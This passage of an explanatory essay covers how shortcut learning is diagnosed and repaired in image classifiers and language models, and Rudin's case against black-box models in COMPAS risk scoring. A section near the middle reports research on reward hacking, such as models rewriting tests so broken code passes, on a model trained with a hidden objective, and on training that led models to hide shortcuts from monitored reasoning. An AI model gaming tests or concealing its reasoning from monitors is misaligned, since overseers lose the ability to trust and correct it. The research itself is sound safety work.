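CFKD had the highest score on six of the nine versions and came second on two. On the squares, where background brightness was the shortcut, it raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 88.3% in one version.

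There are good reasons not to read this as a neutral ranking. Both Delzer and Bender are among the researchers who presented CFKD in 2025, and the CFKD and Group DRO scores in the two papers are identical on the five dataset versions they share, so the later paper doesn't independently confirm the earlier one. CFKD's teacher in the comparison was a model trained on data without the spurious correlation, which gave it information that the other methods lacked. (In their 2025 paper, a human teacher also improved a network on the squares, but less than the model did.)

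DFR was at a particular disadvantage because it works best with images that the network has not trained on, and here it had to reuse training images, usually 32 of them. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so there was almost nothing left to learn. On the follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group, it scored 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%.

Other work shows how much DFR depends on the number of labelled examples. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) applied DFR to a ResNet-50 that used coloured patches to classify skin lesions. Worst-group accuracy was 33.5% without repair, 20.6% after DFR with 25 labelled images per group, and 73.0% with 200. Their own method, which switches off the sparse autoencoder entries that correlate most with the patches, reached about 75% with either 25 or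 200 images per group. But it did worse than DFR on Waterbirds with AlexNet, an older network, so it isn't a general replacement for DFR.

### When the group labels are wrong

In practice, people may not know which images contain the shortcut cue, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with group labels from SpRAy. These labels were almost perfect for the squares, but SpRAy gave no usable labels for four of the nine versions, including both in which the cue was a person's gender. In one set of face images, where the cue was how solid a watermark looked, only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to one rare group belonged there.

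Even these labels needed a lot of human help. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers drew the groups by hand on plots of the heatmaps. They already knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could get the same results.

The average scores fell by 1 to 4 points with SpRAy's labels, but some individual results changed much more. On the follicles, RR-ClArC's score dropped from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the unrepaired network's 72.5%.

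### Choosing a model with two examples

Besides the wrong labels, choosing settings was also a problem. Most of these methods have settings that are usually chosen by training many versions and keeping the one that does best on the validation images. If a rare group has only two of those images, one mistake changes that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over four groups by 12.5, which makes it hard to tell which version is best.

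Suppose a repaired network classifies only 30% of cows on sand correctly. It still has a 9% chance of getting both validation images in that group right. If someone tries 50 such networks and their errors are independent, at least one will almost certainly get both right. A network that is right 90% of the time has a 19% chance of getting at least one wrong, so a worse one might be chosen over it.

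Delzer and Bender saw this happen. On one set of faces with SpRAy's labels, the version of RR-ClArC that did best in validation scored 57.0% on the test images. Another of the top 20 candidates would have roughly matched the 68.7% scored by the best version found with true labels, but there was no reason to pick it based on the validation images. Group DRO's results were steadier, probably because it had fewer settings to try and so fewer chances of a lucky fit.

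CFKD avoids this problem by measuring how often the teacher agrees that a counterfactual shows the other class. If the teacher agrees more often, the network is probably using the right cue. But this depends on good counterfactuals and a reliable teacher. On one version of the breast cancer images, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged at 75.4% and reduced worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not work out why. The generated images looked plausible to them, but they lacked the expertise to judge whether the tissue they showed was healthy.

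## How are shortcuts diagnosed in language models?

An auditor can delete the evidence that a task is supposed to require and check whether a model still gets the answers right. Researchers did this with natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves the matter open (neutral). Simple programs that saw only the hypothesis did much better than chance, although the task should be impossible without the premise.

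### Answers from half the question

One premise in SNLI, a popular dataset for this task, describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that there are at least three people on the dock. The neutral one is that she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradictory one is that she is not taking money for them.

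*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) traces the problem to the crowd workers who wrote these hypotheses. They had habits, such as using "not" in contradictions and adding a purpose to neutral sentences, so a classifier could predict many of the labels from only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis.

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports that on six of ten datasets, a model that saw only the hypothesis did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar cues in hypotheses written by language models, so replacing crowd workers with language models does not solve the problem. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses also did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so the models'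 writing may share some patterns.

A hypothesis-only test doesn't show whether a model still uses the shortcut when it has both sentences.

### Deleting the nouns

A less drastic test removes only part of both sentences. Without its nouns, the contradictory hypothesis about the bamboo seller becomes roughly "A is not taking for any of her". A person would struggle to judge that, but it still contains the word "not".

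If a model still answers correctly, it may be using a shortcut. But large language models train on huge amounts of text from the web, so it may also have memorised the test item. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, a study from November 2026, tried to separate these explanations with eight large language models and several smaller networks trained for the task. They measured the share of above-chance performance that survives the damage:

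R = 100 × (accuracy on damaged input − chance) / (accuracy on intact input − chance)

With three possible answers, chance is 33.3%. A model that falls from 90% to 73% has an R of 39.7/56.7, or 70%.

Damaged input can also push a model towards one answer, which makes it seem to have lost more information than it has. When the nouns were removed from MNLI, another inference dataset, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of items, and its raw accuracy gave an R of only 22%. Where they could, the researchers corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score before picking the highest, which raised the model's R to 49%.

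The table compares MNLI with ANLI, whose writers had to produce hypotheses that fooled strong models. This left less room for simple cues.

| Model | R without nouns, MNLI | R without nouns, ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (trained for the task) | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
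| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43% | 38% |

Every model that answered directly kept much more of its performance on MNLI. Grok 4.7, which writes out reasoning before it answers, was the exception, but the researchers tested it on only 400 items per task and could not correct for its bias toward certain answers.

### Shortcut, memory or knowledge

MNLI is old and widely copied, so memorisation could explain the difference. This can be checked for the OLMo models because their developers publish the training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched an earlier version of that data for runs of 13 words from the test items. They found the premises of 21% of MNLI items and of more than 70% of items in the first two rounds of ANLI. If memorisation explained the difference, MNLI would be expected to have the larger share. Items whose premises were in the data were also no more resistant to damage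 than the rest. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, but not all in the same direction, and about four would be expected to do so by chance.

If the models rely on shortcuts, damaging an item should hurt their performance less when a hypothesis-only classifier gets that item right, as long as the cue words remain. This held for three of the models. When the nouns were missing, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on these items than on the others. The advantage reversed when the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "never". The models accessible only through a company's servers showed no such pattern on MNLI, so memorisation remains possible for those.

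The best evidence comes from new test items that none of the tested models could have seen. The researchers took premises from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses, some in the style of MNLI and some under instructions to avoid its known cues. With nouns removed from the items, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free items. There were only 168 items in one style and 148 in the other, most were labelled by a single volunteer, and the cue-free hypotheses were longer, but neither memorization nor length easily explains the reversal.

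A model may also do well without the evidence because it already knows the facts. BioASQ contains yes/no questions about biomedicine, each with passages of evidence. Without any of these passages, models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance. A classifier that saw only the questions could not beat always giving the most common answer, and there was no sign of memorisation, so prior knowledge of biomedicine probably explains the models' performance.

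These results are more informative about MNLI than about what the models can do. Every large language model scored between 93 and 98% on the cue-free items with their nouns intact, so all of them could draw the inference without the cues. On MNLI itself, a model that draws the inference can score about the same as one that relies on the cues.

### Sentence patterns that stand in for a subject

A cue can also be the grammatical pattern of a sentence. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) defines a pattern as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb ("Where is Paris located?"). If most training questions about geography share this pattern, a model may learn to answer any sentence that has it with a country, whatever the words mean.

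To test this, the researchers took facts from Wikipedia, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a creative work, and gave each type of fact its own sentence pattern. They trained three sizes of OLMo-2 on 21,606 of these sentences. Then they tested the models on the same types of fact, using either the usual pattern or one from another type. They also varied the words. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

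| Wording | Usual pattern | Another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Opposites | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The model did not do well in both columns, as it should have if it had simply memorised that Paris goes with France. Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference, though it should have lowered the model's accuracy if the model had relied on the meaning of the sentence. But the pattern was not enough either, since accuracy fell sharply with random words. The paper's most striking example, a model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is therefore not typical of these models. Size didn't help, as the smallest model lost 0.51 when the pattern changed and the largest lost 0.54.

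The experiment made the shortcut unusually useful to the model. The researchers worded all the sentences neutrally, such as "X is associated with Y", so that no word would reveal the topic. Apart from X itself, the pattern was the only clue to which kind of fact the sentence called for. The experiment shows that language models can learn such a correlation when it is strong, but not how often they do so in ordinary training.

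Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions. When they replaced words with synonyms in a sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 with "in-domain" patterns and 0.48 with the others. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 with both.

This evidence is weaker. The researchers could not see which patterns each model had learned to link with a subject, so they counted a pattern as in-domain if the model answered correctly with its original wording. The other group therefore contains only patterns that the model had already failed on. A model that is sensitive to wording for any reason would tend to do worse on synonyms of those patterns. In the in-domain group, OLMo-2-7B also scored only 0.46 with opposites and 0.15 with random words, although a model that relied on the pattern should have done well on both.

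The researchers could not confirm that GPT-4o or Llama 4 had been trained on FlanV2, so they call their results for those models speculative. They also acknowledge that they did not test models that reason before answering.

### Proposing and checking shortcuts automatically

Both of those studies began with a suspected cue. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, present a program that proposes its own candidates for a text classifier and then tests whether the classifier uses them. It works as follows:

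1. Show a language model batches of training texts without their labels, and have it suggest surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as whether the hypothesis contains "never".
2. Run the code on examples, repair any mistakes and merge patterns that are nearly the same.
3. Keep the patterns that go with a particular label more often than chance would explain, in two separate parts of the data.
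4. Find texts where a pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. Drop the pattern if the classifier gives that label no more often than when the pattern is absent.
5. Have a language model edit texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the answer.
6. Measure the average change in the probability that the classifier gives to the pattern's usual label:

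Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

If removing "never" lowers the probability of "contradiction" from 0.60 to 0.40, the change in probability, Δp, is −0.20. UNMASK counts a pattern as a shortcut if the average drop is statistically significant and larger than a small threshold.

On MNLI, the program selected ten patterns, including the known cues of negation and word overlap between the two sentences. The final test confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar network with more thorough pretraining. One pattern, which paired "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, was strongly associated with contradiction, but neither network relied on it. A strong correlation in the data therefore did not reliably show what the networks had learned.

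Ravuru and Srivastava also tried the program on film reviews and similar texts, where words such as "excellent" are legitimate evidence of opinion. It found ten patterns in each of two datasets, but none of those it could test passed the final step. This is a useful check against false alarms, but it doesn't show that the classifier ignores such words, because an edit that removes "excellent" must keep the review positive and will usually leave or add other positive wording.

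### Using the patterns for repair

Each pattern is a piece of code, so it can also sort the training texts into groups without human labels. On CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic online comments, classifiers tend to treat mentions of certain identities as a sign of toxicity. UNMASK's patterns identified six of the benchmark's eight identities, missing only "male" and "female". Retraining BERT's last layer on balanced groups (deep feature reweighting) raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study reached 70.1% with hand-made labels.

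A simpler search for individual words that predict the label, with the same statistical filter, led to 68.2%. So UNMASK's more complicated patterns seem to help, but much of the gain doesn't require them.

The same repair did not help with inference. A different method did, by training BERT alongside a small model that used only the suspect patterns, so that BERT had less to gain from learning them. On HANS, a test in which shared words are misleading and guessing would score 50%, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0%.

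UNMASK can find only cues that can be expressed in a line of code, which excludes most cues involving topic, style or meaning. Its edits do not always preserve a text's correct answer, although 94 of the 100 edited texts checked did. When several patterns occur in the same text, the program usually removes them together, so Δp can overstate the effect of each one. BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019 and are much smaller than current language models.

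### Finding a cue in the model's activity

A cue such as a person's gender can appear in a text through names, pronouns or life history. Sparse autoencoders represent a layer's activity using a few entries from a large dictionary, and they might gather these signals into entries that people can recognise.

Samuel Marks and colleagues tried this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), with a classifier that told professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. The researchers identified the entries that most affected the classifier's answers and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to the profession. The classifier then relied much less on gender and did better on balanced data. Unlike deep feature reweighting, this method needed no biographies of female professors or male nurses, but someone had to judge each entry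 correctly.

That judgement may not hold for other data, since the entries depend on the texts used to train the autoencoder. Lee and colleagues add that changing an entry can have inconsistent effects across inputs.

Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested these entries more broadly in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder entries with ordinary probes trained on the layer's activity. If the entries correspond to real concepts, they should help most under difficult conditions, such as when the test data differ from the training data. But the entries gave no consistent advantage, and the results on shifted data were weak. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use them to avoid shortcuts. It weakens the idea that the entries are robust by themselves more than it weakens the method in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, where a person removed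 the unwanted entries.

Another approach tries to correct errors without identifying the cue. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge notes showed each of 16 diseases. They changed one gender word in the prompt and left the note alone. Gender was irrelevant to all 16 diagnoses, but the answer changed in 9.7 to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease. (A harmless change to some other word might flip some answers too, so gender may not account for all of this.)

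Their method estimates which answer the model favours at each layer. If the preference grows stronger in later layers, the method reinforces it. If a preference for "yes" fails to grow, the method counteracts it, and if the early and late layers disagree, it changes nothing. This corrected 17.7% of the errors and made 1.3% of the correct answers wrong. For high blood pressure, the share of answers that changed when the gender word changed fell from 53.5% to 38.0%. The model still depended heavily on an irrelevant word, and the method does not show a doctor which word it was.

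### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover an unwanted tendency in a language model without knowing what to look for. Its researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them about this objective.

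Three of the four teams found it. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and their methods included searching the data, examining sparse autoencoder entries and probing the model's behaviour with unusual prompts. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it.

This result is encouraging because the teams started without a specific flaw to look for. But the successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, so their success doesn't show how much they could have found with the weights alone. The training data included documents describing the flaws, which the teams could find and read. An accidental shortcut, such as a link between a hospital's scanner and a disease, comes with no such description.

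### Does written reasoning reveal a shortcut?

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If that text faithfully described how the model reached its answer, reading it might be enough to find a shortcut.

Much of the research on diagnosing shortcuts in language models is about reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task without doing what the developers intended. For example, a model asked to fix a program might rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes. Elsewhere in the study of shortcuts, the word means a rule for classifying inputs, such as "grass means cow".

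Reading a model's reasoning can help diagnose shortcuts. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that a second language model was often far better at catching reward hacking in coding tasks when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only that model's actions and outputs. The second model could be weaker than the first.

But models can also take such shortcuts without mentioning them, and training can make this more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026; quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) describes a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

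If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while the number mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the terms stayed about as frequent throughout, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. This was one small run, not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

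Other parts of training can also make the reasoning misleading. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with a common training penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version. With this penalty, the model learned to take shortcuts while its reasoning described an attempt to solve the problem properly.

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained models to acknowledge in their reasoning when a hint in the prompt had influenced them. The hints pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours A. They then trained the models on tasks that rewarded following other hints. According to a research summary, *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights july 25* (2025), training models to acknowledge hints reduced undetected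 exploitation from 88% to 6%.

A researcher can easily check whether a model relies on a hint of this kind by deleting it and seeing whether the answer changes. The hint is also easy to put into words. But a network that relies on a faint scanner signature or a sentence pattern may be unable to describe that cue, so training it to disclose hints more often may not help expose the cue.

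## Why does Cynthia Rudin want black boxes replaced rather than explained?

The methods for diagnosing a trained network miss some shortcuts and raise false alarms about others. Many researchers try to improve these methods. Rudin argues that when a decision can seriously harm someone, people should instead use an interpretable model from the start, so that they don't need a separate explanation. She posted the argument in 2018, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2019.

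Rudin argues in part that an interpretable model is usually about as accurate as the black box it would replace. Only experiments on real datasets can test that claim. Her case against explanations relies mostly on reasoning and on one much-disputed example, the COMPAS score for predicting rearrest.

### An exact explanation would replace the black box

By "explanation", Rudin means a separate model that reproduces most of a black box's behaviour. If the explanation matched the black box on every input, nobody would need the black box, because people could use the explanation, which they understand. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong about some inputs. For example, one that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%. Rudin concludes that people can't trust such explanations, and therefore can't trust the black box either.

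Rudin's conclusion is too strong for some uses. A developer looking for shortcuts can treat a doubtful explanation as a lead and test it. Someone refused parole is in a worse position, because they get one explanation and can't tell whether it is wrong.

An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still give the wrong reasons for them, as the story about the cow's outline did. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the datasets she has studied, so a second model built to explain the first could predict its outputs fairly well from race. A defendant would then read that the first model predicted an arrest "because they are black", although that model never used race. Rudin suggests calling such explanation models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

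### COMPAS and the dispute about race

Rudin thinks the best-known analysis of COMPAS made this mistake. COMPAS, software from Northpointe (now equivant), rates a defendant's risk of committing another crime from 1 to 10. It uses a secret formula to calculate its scores from some of the 137 entries on a questionnaire. Courts, parole boards and some jails use the scores. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) reviews four years of COMPAS predictions at a jail in New Mexico.

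In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) at the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what the defendants did over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, against 23% of white defendants. The journalists also ran a regression, which estimates the effect of one variable while holding others constant. Black defendants were still more likely to get a high score than white defendants of similar age, sex and criminal history.

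Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, argued that ProPublica's analysis used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a data-processing error that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. But it had little effect on the false positive rates, which measure how often people who did not reoffend were rated as higher risk.

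In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) criticised the regression. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives a formula in which each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. The researchers plotted the scores against age and found that the lowest scores followed a curve instead. They estimated that the general score falls by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, 0.032 up to 50, and 0.021 after that.

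An analyst whose regression handles age too crudely can mistake an effect of age for an effect of race. On the estimated curve, a 26-year-old scores 0.74 points higher than a 44-year-old with the same record. Suppose three quarters of the black defendants and one quarter of the white defendants are 26, and the rest are 44. If the analyst puts everyone in one age band, from 25 to 45, black defendants appear to score 0.37 points higher than white defendants of the same age, even though the score ignores race. ProPublica's published regression used three age bands, which leaves room for the same kind of error, although Rudin and her co-authors say that ProPublica assumed a straight-line effect of age.

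The researchers then subtracted the age curve and tried to predict the rest of each score from criminal history, with and without race. Including race hardly improved the predictions, reducing the typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506 with the most accurate method. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race, apart from race's links with age and criminal history.

This is a reason to doubt the regression, but it doesn't show that COMPAS is fair. Rudin and colleagues had data on only four of the 26 questionnaire items behind the general score, and they acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify their reconstruction. Like ProPublica, they were explaining a black box from the outside, and they faced many of the same difficulties. The gap between 45% and 23% also remains, because it doesn't depend on the regression. Rudin and colleagues answer that a model using age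 alone would be just as unfair by that measure, because black defendants in the data tend to be younger. Whether that makes the gap acceptable is a question about fairness that can't be answered with a formula.

Northpointe replied that the formula in its guide was an informal description and that its variables might be transformed in ways the guide did not cover. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker took this reply as a sign that they had been right about age. They pointed out that the guide had printed an equation, which any practitioner or reporter might take literally. If the formula had been public, both sides could have looked up how it used age.

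### The husky and the flute

An explanation of an image classifier may show only which parts of an image the network uses. Rudin illustrates this with a photograph of a Siberian husky. A classifier calculates a score for every label it can assign, so a saliency map can show the evidence for any label, including a wrong one. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same, and both highlight the dog. A person who saw only the husky map might conclude that the network had recognised a dog's face. The flute map undermines that conclusion because it highlights the same part of the photograph as evidence for a musical instrument.

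Rudin blames this partly on saliency maps' tendency to highlight edges, whichever label they are meant to explain. She also criticises researchers for showing only the map for the correct label. If the maps for all labels are alike, that map would look just as convincing for a network that is always wrong.

One photograph can't show how often this happens, and some attribution methods distinguish between labels better than others. Location can also be enough to expose a shortcut when the highlighted area is clearly irrelevant, like the copyright tag in the corner of the horse photographs. The objection is much stronger when the shortcut overlaps the object, as a faint pattern in an animal's coat would.

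### Facts that the score leaves out

Judges and doctors often have information that a model doesn't use. The COMPAS risk score, for instance, doesn't include the current charge. Someone accused of kidnapping who has no earlier record can get the lowest score, and the judge has to decide how much to add for the kidnapping. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that the score doesn't include the charge.

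Suppose a defendant has just finished a drug treatment programme. If a score with a public formula adds one point for recent drug use, a judge can see that the programme might justify subtracting about one point. COMPAS has a section on substance abuse, but the judge can't see how much it contributed to the score. If the judge lowers the estimate because of the programme, that might correct for something COMPAS missed, or it might count the same fact twice, as a radiologist might do with a patient's sex.

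In their 2020 reply, Rudin and colleagues say a judge in this position can ignore the score, which leaves the decision to a person whose reasoning is also hidden, or follow it closely, which lets a supposedly advisory score determine the decision. They still want judges to use data, because they believe unaided judges are more biased and inconsistent than statistical scores. They suggest giving judges a score they understand and limiting how far they can depart from it, for example by letting outside facts lower the risk but never raise it.

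### Mistakes on the form

A long questionnaire gives people more chances to make mistakes. Rudin says that COMPAS uses more than 130 factors and supposes that staff enter 1% of them wrongly. If the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) would contain at least one.

The 137 entries cover the whole form, and many don't affect the risk scores. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018) says that most of the entries assess a person's needs, such as treatment or training, and that the risk assessment has only six inputs. In 2020, Rudin and her co-authors accepted that the score for violent crime uses at most 26 entries. The table shows how much this changes the result.

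| Entries counted | Number | Forms with at least one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The whole form, by Rudin's count | 130 | 73% |
| Most that the violence score can use | 26 | 23% |
| Inputs, by the company's count | 6 | 6% |

The 23% figure is probably the fairest for the violence score. The guide's formula combines a few subscales, each calculated from several answers, so its six inputs could depend on many more entries. But the 1% error rate is only an assumption, and some mistakes would be too small to change a score on the 1-to-10 scale. The 2018 paper also overstates the problem by suggesting that a 1% error rate could put multiple mistakes on almost every form. With 137 entries, about 40% of forms would have two or more.

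A parole board denied Glenn Rodríguez parole after someone miscalculated his COMPAS score. He noticed the error on his form only afterwards, and couldn't get the decision changed because, without the formula, he couldn't show that the error had affected his score. Rudin and colleagues also found people in the Broward County data who had long or violent records but the lowest possible score. They suspect that someone entered the records wrongly or left them out, but only the company could check.

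A simple public formula reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. In California, where the scoring system was very simple, someone greatly understated a defendant's criminal history when entering it. The court released him before trial, and he murdered a bystander.

Rudin's last objection is that an explanation adds a second model to debug. Suppose a bank's black box refuses a loan, and the explanation attributes the refusal to the applicant's postcode. The black box may be using postcodes when it shouldn't, or the explanation may be wrong, and the bank has to find out which before it can fix anything. Saliency maps were often wrong in this way in the experiments with planted hospital tags, where they highlighted the tag even when the network didn't use it.

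### COMPAS is secret, not a deep network

Experts designed COMPAS by hand, without a standard machine-learning algorithm. Rudin herself notes that, unlike a deep network, it would apparently be interpretable if the company published it.

This limits how much COMPAS can support the wider argument. Rodríguez couldn't challenge his score because the formula was secret. Mistakes on forms come from having many entries, so a public formula with 137 entries would have them too. A network that reads an X-ray has no questionnaire. The dispute about race is the most relevant to deep networks, because it shows how an explanation can attribute a score to a variable that the model may not use. But secrecy made that mistake harder to avoid, because ProPublica could not change one defendant's age on the form and see how the score changed. Researchers can do this with the inputs to a deep network if they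 have a copy of it.

COMPAS is therefore a good argument for disclosure but a much weaker one against explaining complicated models. The experiments with planted cues are better evidence on whether to explain such models.

Rudin's other main example does involve machine learning. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google showed air quality ratings from the company BreezoMeter. Its model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when several other models rated it as dangerous and people were reporting ash on their cars. The model was proprietary, so outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong. She argues that companies have too little reason to prevent such errors, since they profit from selling predictions and don't necessarily suffer the consequences of a wrong one.

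Companies sometimes defend secrecy by saying that people would game a public formula. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should be hard to improve without improving the thing it measures, as when someone raises a credit score by paying their debts. Her reply works for criminal records, which are hard to fake, but less well for the COMPAS question about how hard it is to find a job above minimum wage, because a defendant who knew the scoring could give a better answer. Rudin and her co-authors doubt that courts should collect such answers.

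### Can a partial explanation be useful?

An explanation can be correct without describing the whole model. "Replacing the sand with grass changes the network's answer on 40% of these photographs" can be exactly true even if nobody understands the rest of the network. A sufficient reason, which is a set of inputs that guarantees an answer, is also exact. Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies to simplified copies of a model, not to statements like these.

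She also concedes that explanations can reveal shortcuts. Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia, and it relied on an irrelevant mark. She writes that this would never have gone unnoticed if they had used an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model". That may be too optimistic, since people in Adebayo and colleagues' study often failed to reject a faulty model even when they were shown an explanation.

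Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even an accurate model with a faithful explanation can't by itself show scientists how a phenomenon works. For example, a network might reliably predict a disease from a bright spot on a scan, and an explanation might correctly identify the spot, even though the spot plays no part in causing the disease. Scientists can use explanations to form hypotheses, but they then have to test them by other means. Interpretable models have the same limit. Rudin points out that the variables in a model that predicts rearrest don't show what causes crime.

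Partial explanations are least satisfactory for the person affected by a decision. One popular kind is the counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have qualified for the loan if you had $1,000 less debt". This can be true but not very helpful, because the same applicant might also have qualified by earning $500 more a week, and the computer can't determine which change is easier for them. Rudin doubts that lenders could find out, because people's estimates of how hard a change would be for them are difficult to collect and may be wrong.

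### The case for a well-tested black box

Other philosophers and scientists argue that people don't need to understand a tool if they have good evidence that it works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still use lithium for mood disorders without fully understanding it. He argues that carefully testing a medical system's accuracy can matter more than explaining its outputs.

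Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma made a similar argument in 2021, which they call computational reliabilism. On their view, researchers are justified in believing an algorithm's results if its process gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if they can't inspect its workings. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, apply this idea to astronomy, where an algorithm has to choose among the many different images that fit the sparse data from radio telescopes. They argue that astronomers can use an opaque algorithm for this, but should trust it only where other methods provide independent checks on its results.

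Rudin would probably reply that the tests can contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, as they did for the pneumonia network. That network was reliable on the mixture of patients from its original hospitals, but it is hard to know where it stops being reliable, because that depends on which cue it uses.

This also weakens the comparison with aspirin. In a randomised drug trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to come from the hospital or the patients' age. A test on held-out X-rays doesn't rule out those influences in this way. An AI tool could also be tested in a randomised trial, where chance decides which patients' doctors use it and researchers compare the patients' health afterwards. That would be much better evidence than a test score, though a new scanner could still change the tool's accuracy after the trial.

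An interpretable model can also learn from misleading data. In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2020), a commentary on the COMPAS paper, Alexandra Chouldechova argues that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to detect in a simple model than in a black box. She cites a study of a health-care algorithm in which simple statistics revealed unfair treatment. Rudin and colleagues answer that in many real cases bias would be much easier to see in an interpretable model. Both can be right, because a person can spot the variable "hospital" in a short formula but can't tell from the formula that police recorded some neighbourhoods' crimes more thoroughly than others'.

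Whether testing is enough therefore depends on how good the checks are. Astronomers can compare several algorithms, and a hospital can follow up its patients. Courts get much poorer feedback on a score like COMPAS. If a judge keeps someone in jail because of a high score, nobody can find out whether that person would have committed a crime if released, so some of the most harmful errors never appear in the data.

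### Two policy proposals

Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model with the same performance exists. A company that sold a black box anyway could face consequences like those for false advertising. To replace the income from secret formulas, she suggests paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and releasing it to the public. She acknowledges that a ban applied too broadly could discourage companies from working on useful systems.

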